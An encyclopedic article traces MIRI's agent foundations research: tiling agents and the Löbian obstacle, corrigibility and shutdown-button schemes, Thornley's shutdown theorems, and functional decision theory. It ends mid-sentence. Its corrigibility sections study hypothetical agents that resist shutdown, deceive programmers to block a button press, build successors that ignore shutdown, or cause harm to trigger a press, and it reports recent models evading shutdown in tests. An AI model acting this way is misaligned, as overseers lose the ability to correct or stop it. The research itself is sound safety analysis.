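# Eliezer Yudkowsky's technical work in MIRI's agent foundations program, 2013–2020

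## The program's aims, and how a self-modifying agent could trust its successor

Agent foundations is a research program on the mathematics of how an ideal or highly capable agent reasons, decides and changes itself. It belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which turned to this work in earnest in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, co-wrote three of the program's best-known papers, on agents that build successors (2013), agents that accept shutdown (2015) and decision theory (2017).

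MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. It took its present name after Singularity University bought the institute's annual conference and the two organizations agreed to end the confusion between them. MIRI (2013) announced "a singular focus on research" after handing its rationality training to the Center for Applied Rationality, and MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a move away from "movement-building". The mission was still to make sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

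Much of the program describes an agent by its preferences. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an action has a 60 percent chance of an outcome with utility 10 and otherwise yields 0, its expected utility is 6, and an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed 5.

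An agent like this has reason to care about the goals of its successors, the agents it builds, including modified versions of itself, because a successor with a different utility function would steer toward outcomes that the present agent scores lower. So before an AI rewrites its own code, it needs reason to be confident that the rewritten version will pursue the same goals, and that they will survive all later rewrites. The program's first major paper is about what could justify that confidence.

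### Starting from an agent nobody could build

The paper is Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft whose best-known version dates from October 2013. An agent design "tiles" if it approves building further agents of nearly the same design, without limit, as one tile repeats across a floor. Yudkowsky's announcement of an earlier version, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, credits the research to himself and Herreshoff, with substantial refinement at a workshop in November 2012 and more at another in April 2013. MIRI (2013) counts the November meeting as its first workshop. It lasted eight days and had four participants: Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google, and Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley. One of the draft's two main technical devices comes from Herreshoff and the other from Benja Fallenstein.

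Its agents reason by formal proof, with unlimited time. In his announcement, Yudkowsky concedes that this is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" and defends the choice with an analogy to chess. He argues that describing a program that would play perfect chess on an infinitely fast computer does not get anyone close to building Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But a person who could not describe even that program would be confused about what playing chess involves, and would have no hope of building one that runs on a real computer. Yudkowsky admits that the analogy might fail for self-modifying AI.

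A more specific reason to use proof is that small risks add up over repeated self-modifications. Suppose each modification carries an independent 0.1 percent chance of corrupting the agent's goals. After a thousand modifications, the chance that at least one has done so is about 63 percent. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some risk of this kind every time, but a proof does not if its axioms are true, because the thousandth proof is as reliable as the first. Early self-modification would also happen inside a computer chip, which is about as predictable as a physical environment can be.

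### The Löbian obstacle

Take an agent A1 with a goal G, which is considering whether to build an agent A0. Both follow one rule: perform an act only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the act achieves G. (A theory here is a set of axioms with rules of inference, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.) A1 should not have to work out in advance which acts A0 will choose, since a successor whose every move A1 can predict is hardly more capable than A1. It has to reason about A0's acts in general:

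1. A1 inspects A0's code and proves that, if A0 performs any act b, then T contains a proof that b achieves G.
2. A1 needs to conclude that, if A0 performs any act b, then b does achieve G.
3. To get from the first statement to the second, A1 must have, for every b, the principle "if T proves that b achieves G, then b achieves G".

A1 already relies on T for each of its own acts, but it acts only on what it can prove, so it also has to prove the principle inside T. Löb's theorem, due to the logician Martin Löb, restricts when it can do this. If a consistent theory strong enough to do basic arithmetic proves "if φ is provable in this theory, then φ is true", it already proves φ.

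The proof starts from the assumption that T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Gödel's techniques make it possible to construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". Reasoning inside T, suppose that L has a proof. Then "if L is provable, then φ" is provable, and so is "L is provable", because a proof of L can be checked. These two give a proof of φ, so φ is true by the starting assumption. T has therefore established that if L is provable, then φ, which is what L states. This means T has proved L, so L is provable and φ follows.

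This is a problem for A1, because if T proved the principle for every act b, T would also prove that every act achieves G. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a similar absurdity for an agent that departs from a default policy only when it can prove the departure is at least as good. If the agent fully trusted its own theory, it could prove that its successor's default is the worst possible policy. Without that trust, it cannot justify even an obviously safe rewrite. Thus a proof-based agent cannot in general trust a successor that reasons with the same axioms, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. The obstacle can arise even when nothing is wrong with the successor, since a person who accepts T can see from outside that A0 is as reliable as A1.

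The simplest workaround is to let the successor use weaker axioms. Call ZFC T₀, and let each theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₇ can then trust a successor using T₆. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches T₀, where the argument stops working. Starting higher only delays this. Even if the levels continue into the infinite ordinals, which extend counting past all the finite numbers, every descending path reaches the bottom in finitely many steps. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, which conflicts with the goal of self-improvement.

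### Two workarounds and what they cost

Herreshoff's method, infinite descent, uses an endless sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, so T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. The naive version fails because T₀ can show that raising every index by one in any of its own proofs gives a proof in T₁. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, and Löb's theorem applies again.

Herreshoff's repair numbers all possible proofs and lets Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory close to ZFC. An agent can check this condition mechanically for any particular n whenever it needs to. Proving it for all n at once would prove ZF consistent, which a theory of ordinary arithmetic cannot do. The step of raising every index therefore fails, and the system is consistent, with every theory in the sequence at least as strong as arithmetic.

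This approach has a strange drawback, because T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, which means that set theory is inconsistent. The proof works by showing that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. An agent built on T₀ would therefore expect a long enough search to turn up a contradiction in mathematics that almost every mathematician relies on.

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism makes the same trick more explicit. It adds to the language a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for an unspecified whole number. The new axiom says that if κ is greater than zero and the theory proves a statement, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. When A0 proves an act safe for κ steps, A1 may conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. A0 starts one step later than A1, so the shorter guarantee still covers the κ steps that A1 needs. The theory is consistent with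 κ equal to 0, and a model for any value can be used to build one for the next. Seen from outside the theory, κ can therefore be arbitrarily large, but an agent reasoning inside the theory can never establish how large it is. It is also unclear what κ would mean in an agent's view of the world, or why an agent should care about safety for only κ steps.

Both devices show that Löb's theorem does not rule out tiling. They also meet what the draft calls the Vingean principle. Under this principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting its specific actions. A further requirement, the naturalistic principle, is that an agent should regard itself and its successors as ordinary parts of the world.

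The draft makes much less progress on uncertainty and limited computing power. Proof is monotonic, meaning that new premises never invalidate it, but new evidence can lower a probability, so A1 cannot adopt A0's probable conclusions the way it adopts A0's theorems. The draft offers what its abstract calls a "very crude extension" to expected utility and leaves the basic decision rule open. An agent with limited computing power also cannot search every option for the best one. A rule of accepting any option that is good enough is too weak, because it would also approve a successor that is merely good enough. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed instead that an agent replace itself with a version it can prove is better, but Yudkowsky considered this underspecified.

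### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky showed in a brief 2013 note that an agent can trust its successors too much, a problem MIRI called the procrastination paradox. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants a button pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later still. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version of the agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

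The agent's argument for not pressing the button requires only that it trust its successor's reasoning. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent confined to ZFC from completing this argument, so the agent presses the button. Any solution to the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing the paradox back.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a later construction that improves on the 2013 devices because the agent no longer has to believe anything false, though it still has to proceed by proof. The construction is an infinite sequence of theories, all of whose theorems are true. Each theory trusts the next about claims that some computer-checkable property holds at every time step. "The AI does not destroy the world" has this form, but "somebody eventually presses the button" does not. If the agent also discounts future rewards, so that later ones count for less, it can put its utility comparisons into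 this form and justify an unlimited series of rewrites.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

The obvious complaint about this line of work is that agents in the real world act on probabilities and can prove hardly anything they need to know. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement made a broader objection, that one could equally model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that tunes its own weights, and that work on any one model is very unlikely to prove relevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formal attempt lets people state exactly what it cannot do, and that a list of the properties the tiling design lacks would be worth having.

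Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons of their own for using logic. The first is that logic, though poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world, is well suited to reasoning about source code, which is what an agent inspects when it considers a successor. This applies less well to present-day language models, whose behavior depends mostly on billions of learned numbers and relatively little on code that anyone wrote. Their second, stronger reason is that the paradoxes recur when probabilities replace proofs.

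The logician Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent, sufficiently strong theory can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, 2013) replaces truth with probability. Its system can refer to the probabilities it assigns, and whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The paper proves that a coherent assignment of this kind exists.

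The system avoids the liar paradox by assigning probability 1 to the sentence "this sentence has probability less than 1", while also assigning probability 1 to the claim that this sentence's probability is below 1 by an infinitesimal amount. This seemed to offer a way around Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects the system in almost the same form as it affects proof-based ones.

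Positive results for agents that maximize expected utility took another decade. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 remark that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. They count one agent as trusting another when it would not prefer to modify the other if it could. The agents they study follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following this theory picks the act it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

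In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. A short proof shows that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on its outward behavior and not on how it arrives at that behavior. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it, so the two are worth the same. Demski and colleagues rightly find this unsatisfying, because when one calculation settles everything, there is no later self for the agent to trust.

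In the other version, the agent chooses one act at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red on the other press, it chooses red on this one. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorem has to assume that these situations don't arise.

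The main result is that an agent loses nothing by leaving a future choice open if it knows that its future self will maximize expected utility. Under the fairness assumption, a self-modification that forces a future act is worth the same as only pretending to make it, in a case where the future self would have done that act anyway. Neither can be worth more than the best present act combined with the best future one. The agent needs to know only the rule by which its later self decides, which is the kind of trust the Vingean principle calls for.

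Demski and colleagues admit that the theorem rests on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may alter only one future choice. The agent must also estimate the value of its future best act as accurately as if it already knew which act that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so an indifferent agent might still modify itself. The three call their results mathematical sketches. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with the research, Demski also mentions a colleague's limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

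An undated note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the chess-move assumption. Its author, a mathematics doctoral student who signs as Ed, lets the agent misjudge the value of its future best act by some margin and argues that its preference for self-modification then cannot exceed that margin. With repeated learning, the average error shrinks toward zero. The argument still allows only one altered choice per modification.

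### Self-improvement in language-model systems

By 2026 the problem had also appeared in research on AI systems that revise their own prompts, tools and code. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle as a reason a system cannot fully certify its successor, and instead proposes an architecture based on approximate trust over a limited horizon.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit that does not depend on Löb's theorem. It concerns an automated gate that must always decide whether a proposed new version of a program is an improvement. For any such gate, one can write a program that consults the gate about itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. So no such gate can accept all the improvements and nothing else. Adding randomness to the gate does not remove the limit.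 A computer has checked the central proofs.

This does not rule out the agents in the tiling literature, which never needed to recognize every improvement. An agent that rejects any successor it cannot verify may still be safe. The Löbian obstacle is a different problem, in which the agent rejects nearly every successor, including near-copies of itself.

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting how long each test runs and how many proposals the gate considers, much as working systems do, but the guarantee then covers only the score on the limited test. They construct a chain of updates in which that score rises at every step while the program's true performance falls.

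## Corrigibility: designing an agent that accepts being shut down

An agent that keeps its goals every time it rewrites itself, which was the aim of the tiling work, also keeps any mistake its programmers made in specifying them. It also has a reason to stop them from fixing the mistake, since that would change its goals. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a way to build a capable agent without this incentive.

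MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from October 2014, credits the work to the institute's research team, which was Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, and to Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The four did not record who contributed what, apart from crediting Armstrong with the idea behind the main technical device. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, which includes at least the following:

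1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself, and builds new agents only if those are corrigible too.

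### Penalties and uncertainty

Soares and colleagues argue against the obvious remedy of subtracting utility when the agent deceives the programmers, blocks the button and so on. The agent would still have an incentive to get whatever the deception could have gained. It would therefore search for ways to influence the programmers that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover, and a smarter-than-human agent might find one. They argue that building an agent that runs this search is a mistake even if the search is sure to fail. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

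Making the agent unsure of its goals does not help enough either, because it can learn only about questions its instructions leave open, so it can't discover that the instructions themselves were wrong. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, and expect to voice their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

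Later work found that uncertainty about human preferences can lead an agent to accept shutdown. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent that tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing what they are will obey a shutdown order from a human who always gives the best order, because the order is evidence that shutting down is best. But Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, point out that the same agent may ignore a less rational human, and may also ignore orders if it starts with inaccurate beliefs about what the human could want. Inaccurate starting beliefs are the kind of error that programmers should be able to correct, according to the 2015 paper.

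### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The paper reduces the problem to three steps. The agent acts, then observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, then acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, which is their first and possibly flawed attempt to describe what they want, and a shutdown utility function, which rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two into one function that meets five desiderata:

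1. It rewards shutting down if the programmers press the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to cause the press.
4. It leads the agent to build other agents only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it has the agent maximize its normal utility.

The simplest combination uses the normal utility if nobody presses the button and pays a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent's default act is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. Another act is worth only 9 but cuts that chance to 10 percent, perhaps by deceiving the programmers. A third is also worth 9 and raises the chance to 90 percent. The agent's expected utility then depends on the shutdown reward:

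| Act | Reward of 5 | Reward of 9 | Reward of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.5 | **9.5** | 11.0 |
| Prevent the press | **8.6** | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Cause the press | 5.4 | 9.0 | **11.7** |

For a reward r, the default act has an expected utility of 5 + 0.5r and the preventive act 8.1 + 0.1r, so the agent takes the preventive act over the default whenever r is below 7.75. Causing the press has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.9r, which beats the default whenever r is above 10.25. Setting the reward too high may be the more alarming mistake, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

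Rewards between 7.75 and 10.25 look safe only because manipulation lowers the agent's utility by a full unit in this example. If the two manipulative acts yielded 9.9, the safe range would shrink to between 9.775 and 10.025, and as the loss approaches zero, the range narrows to 10. The programmers would have to match the reward to the utility the agent expects from continuing, which changes as it operates. For example, an agent that was indifferent to shutdown will resist it after winning the lottery.

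### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010) had already proposed, in *Utility indifference*, that the agent make this adjustment itself. He imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would plan to take control of the detonator first. If it valued the worlds where the explosives go off exactly as much as the worlds where they do not, it would have no reason to do so. To make the values equal, Armstrong adjusts the utility of each world where the explosives go off, subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where they do not.

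The 2015 paper adapts the idea to its three-step model. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction term that depends on its first act, a:

f(a) = (expected normal utility after a, if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility after a, if somebody does)

Suppose that shutting down has a utility of 3. After the default act the correction is 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. After either manipulative act the correction is 6, so the agent expects 9. The agent therefore chooses the default act, and would do so even if manipulation lowered its utility only very slightly. The correction is fixed before the agent's final act, so it does not affect which final act scores best, and an agent that sees the button pressed shuts down.

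As a result, until the agent observes whether the button has been pressed, it behaves exactly like a maximizer of its normal utility that is certain nobody will ever press the button. Both of the method's failures follow from this.

### Disobedient successors and managed news

Suppose the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site. Software that ignores the shutdown button gives a normal utility of 10, while software that obeys it takes slightly more effort and gives 9.99. If the programmers press the button and the machinery keeps going, the shutdown utility is −1,000. The correction term compensates by adding 1,010, so the agent expects 10 from the disobedient software whether or not the button is pressed, and it picks that software. The paper proves that the agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, to make its successors obey the button, however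 bad the shutdown function rates the consequences.

Armstrong warned in 2010 that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care. According to Soares and colleagues, a later version of Armstrong's method avoids this failure, but its agents still act as if they held false beliefs and so take bad gambles.

In the paper's other example, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility, given an unpressed button, is 10. The correction term gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10, although heads is no more likely than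 before.

Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory. In a more complex setting, an agent that cannot reach its button might commit to acting destructively after any disappointing outcome, so that the programmers press the button.

They thought that having the agent reason about what its acts cause might fix this failure, and in 2016 Taylor proposed such a method, causal indifference. As Carey and Everitt describe it, the agent plans for both a press and no press, and gives each a weight that its own acts cannot change. In the coin example, it would consider both results of the toss with the button unpressed, so the arm would gain it nothing. The agent also has a reason to build machinery that stops on command, because it always plans for a press. However, it has no incentive to keep the human properly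 informed, and a human who doesn't know what the agent is doing may not press the button when it matters.

The 2015 paper also leaves open how many resources an agent should devote to keeping its successors obedient. An agent told to ensure their obedience "at all costs" might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building, since stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby.

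### Attempts to meet the five desiderata

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, argues that part of the problem with successors comes from the 2015 model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect its shutdown behavior. Holtman puts the function inside the world and simulates an agent that runs a car factory. The agent gains 2 units of utility for each petrol car it makes until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. An electric car always earns 1. Without a correction term, the agent diverts production capacity to lobbying to delay the button press. Adding the term stops the lobbying, but the agent still invests in a better petrol line in the last step before the button press and never uses it.

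Holtman writes that the final design satisfies all five desiderata. An added penalty leads the agent to choose a second petrol line that it can stop over one that it cannot. But the penalty would not apply to a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown function counts only finished cars. To cover such cases, Holtman assumes that a capable agent will want to keep control of whatever it builds for its own purposes. This may often be true, but the design then assumes an answer to the problem that the 2015 paper could not solve.

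Carey and Everitt classify Holtman's design as an indifference method and conclude that no algorithm yet meets all of the 2015 criteria. They propose a more testable target, "shutdown instructability", which concerns the agent's behavior rather than its intentions. The agent must shut down when asked. It must also ensure that the human asks whenever stopping would be better than continuing, and it must never make itself so indispensable that stopping it does net harm. They prove that an agent meeting these conditions has a non-negative expected value for the human. Their algorithm for building such an agent imposes the conditions as constraints, but stating those constraints exactly requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that anyone who had this function could tell the agent to maximize it and would have much less need of a shutdown button.

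*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five criteria across a broad class of decision problems. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that safety rewards rule out dangerous acts before the agent considers its task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it, and claims the method works for any goal.

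### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks which features of an agent create the difficulty. The first of three theorems covers agents that meet six conditions. Most are ordinary requirements of consistent choice, such as thinking at least one step ahead and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. A more specific condition is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of tampering. Any such agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers it unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers it pressed.

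The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about when they shut down. It assumes completeness, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. For example, an agent might be able to discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. If it always prefers more facts within a life of a given length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 possible comparisons between a short life and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down.

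The third theorem shows that a patient agent will give up immediate gains to avoid being shut down. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts in the next step than 50 now, and values shutting down the same as finding nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will sacrifice more, but an agent with no patience is not very useful.

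To be sure of avoiding this behavior, designers need an agent that violates at least one condition. Thornley finds no condition whose violation is clearly both helpful and possible in a useful agent. An agent trained to dislike tampering with the button might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers thought of. Thornley considers giving up completeness more promising. An agent with incomplete preferences could lack any preference between a short life and a long one, even after someone adds a few more facts to one of them.

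Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents along these lines to collect coins in small grid worlds while choosing at random between games of different lengths. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best play for a game of the same length. Even if a longer game would yield a thousand times as many coins, the agent has no tendency to choose it. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness. Some loss of usefulness looks hard to avoid, because wanting a longer game for the sake of more coins also gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown.

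Thorstad also argues that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, and still drop it when told to. Likewise, an AI that learns its operators want it off has evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. This helps only if the AI cares about the disaster or about what its operators want. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue it will not, but says the theorem does not show this. The 2015 paper started from a utility function that its programmers could not trust, so much of this disagreement is about how badly wrong an AI's goals are likely to be.

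### What Yudkowsky and Soares concluded

In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that MIRI ran workshops on the problem with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and "nobody came up with a really good idea". They don't consider the subject exhausted, because the world has put far less effort into it than into string theory.

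They also "somewhat wish" they had not framed the problem as a choice between normal operation and shutdown, and would now prefer a name like "the preference-learning problem". A button press is one bit of information about what the agent should want. The underlying question was how an agent could keep learning its preferences from people without disabling the learning or manipulating them into giving convenient answers. The agent also should not predict what it will end up learning and then ignore people who say the learning process itself contains a mistake.

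Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from their lack of success that corrigibility is "anti-natural", a term they use in another page of the resources, *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*. They argue that the thinking that gets an agent around obstacles in its work also gets it around its programmers' safeguards. They expect the difficulties of the simple models to reappear in real systems, along with further complications.

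Readers disputed this when *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprinted parts of the resources on the forum LessWrong. One commenter objected that the 2015 paper covers only agents that maximize expected utility, and that the arguments for this restriction are weak. Another said that expected utility theory describes humans, companies and language models badly, partly because it ignores the resources that computation requires. A defender replied that it is still the best available theory of rational agents, and that its gaps are no reason to discard its predictions. Another commenter thought that building a safe agent without the theory would probably be harder.

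Thornley's theorems partly answer the objection, because they apply to a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximizers. But the second and third theorems still require completeness, an assumption the critics doubt. The 2015 paper acknowledged that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization, so the failures it describes are better evidence against simple combinations of utility functions than against corrigibility in general.

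### The concept in work on current models

Writers now apply the term to deployed language models. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Anthropic's model Claude, uses it for an AI's tendency to let humans change its values. The post answers a critic who thought safety researchers had set a test no AI could pass, since they would consider an AI dangerous if it resisted retraining and easy to turn evil if it accepted. It replies that researchers had argued for corrigibility for almost a decade, so they had not invented the standard after seeing how Claude behaved.

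*ShutdownMod* (2026) also cites the 2015 paper and presents a way to turn any record of a model's actions into a shutdown test. In similar tests, some recent models have evaded shutdown to finish a task, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed most or all of this behavior.

Paul Christiano, who took part in MIRI's first workshop, has a more hopeful view of corrigibility. He argues that an agent only needs to be roughly corrigible at first. Even if it knows its overseer's preferences imperfectly, it knows that the overseer would want the errors fixed, so it will help fix them and will build successors that are more corrigible. He describes this as a basin of attraction. If it exists, developers could reach corrigibility by testing and repairing their models, without first solving the problem posed in 2015.

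*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares this to testing a new type of cargo ship on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they find and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. An AI that has helped redesign itself over many research projects is similarly far from the conditions of its early tests, and training away each visible fault may only teach it to pass those tests. The author accepts that better tools for inspecting models would improve the odds, but expects the gains to level off once developers have fixed everything they can detect. The author bases this forecast largely on attempts to imagine flaws that testing would miss, and admits that this method could overstate the danger.

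## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's decision procedure

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether managing the news, as the agent with the button-pressing arm did, is always a mistake. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had done. According to causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the act with the best effects. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that both are wrong and propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed or predicted.

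### Where the theories disagree

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

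An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. If it takes only box B, it has a 99 percent chance of $1,000,000, which is worth $990,000 on average. If it takes both boxes, it has a 1 percent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 percent chance of $1,000, which is worth $11,000 on average, so it takes only box B. A CDT agent reasons that it cannot change what is already in box B. Whatever the chance that box B is full, taking box A as well adds $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor has usually foreseen this and left box B empty, so the agent gets only $1,000.

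CDT does better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99 percent of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1 percent of other people. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes because abstaining would not change whether it has the lesion.

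In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that no rational agent could consistently take one box and also smoke. An FDT agent does both. Yudkowsky had defended this combination in a 2010 paper on timeless decision theory, arguing that the two problems differ in a way that matters even to a CDT agent. Before the predictor makes her prediction, a CDT agent would bind itself to take one box, because that raises its chance of getting the million. It would not bind itself to avoid smoking, because that would not improve its chance of survival.

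CDT and EDT both do badly in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city if the agent will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. Once in the city, a CDT agent would gain nothing by paying, and an EDT agent would treat paying as bad news because it would be $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them to die. An FDT agent would pay, so it can promise honestly and gets the ride.

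Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion problem "badly confused", because the agent has to be unsure of its own desires. The correlation would also vanish in a population of EDT agents, since none of them would smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer XOR blackmail, a case from earlier work by Soares and Fallenstein. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter to demand $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent won't. An EDT agent pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and a predictor can exploit such an agent whenever it has none.

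| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Abstains | Smokes | Smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| XOR blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |

### Two calculators

FDT depends on distinguishing predictors from lesions. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, and their designs may differ, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can infer what the other will display. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say their behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function.

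Ordinary correlation does not create this kind of dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. The lesion is linked to smoking in the same way. The predictor and the agent are more like two calculators doing the same calculation, because the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure. If her model has flaws, the dependence is weaker but does not disappear.

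All three theories tell an agent to maximize expected utility, which the paper writes as

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, and U(oⱼ) is the utility of a possible outcome. P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability of that outcome in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. The theories differ only in how they construct this hypothetical:

1. An EDT agent conditions on the act, as it would on any other evidence, and keeps every correlation.
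2. A CDT agent changes the act and whatever the act causes, and holds everything else fixed.
3. An FDT agent changes the output of its decision procedure and whatever depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

The FDT rule is

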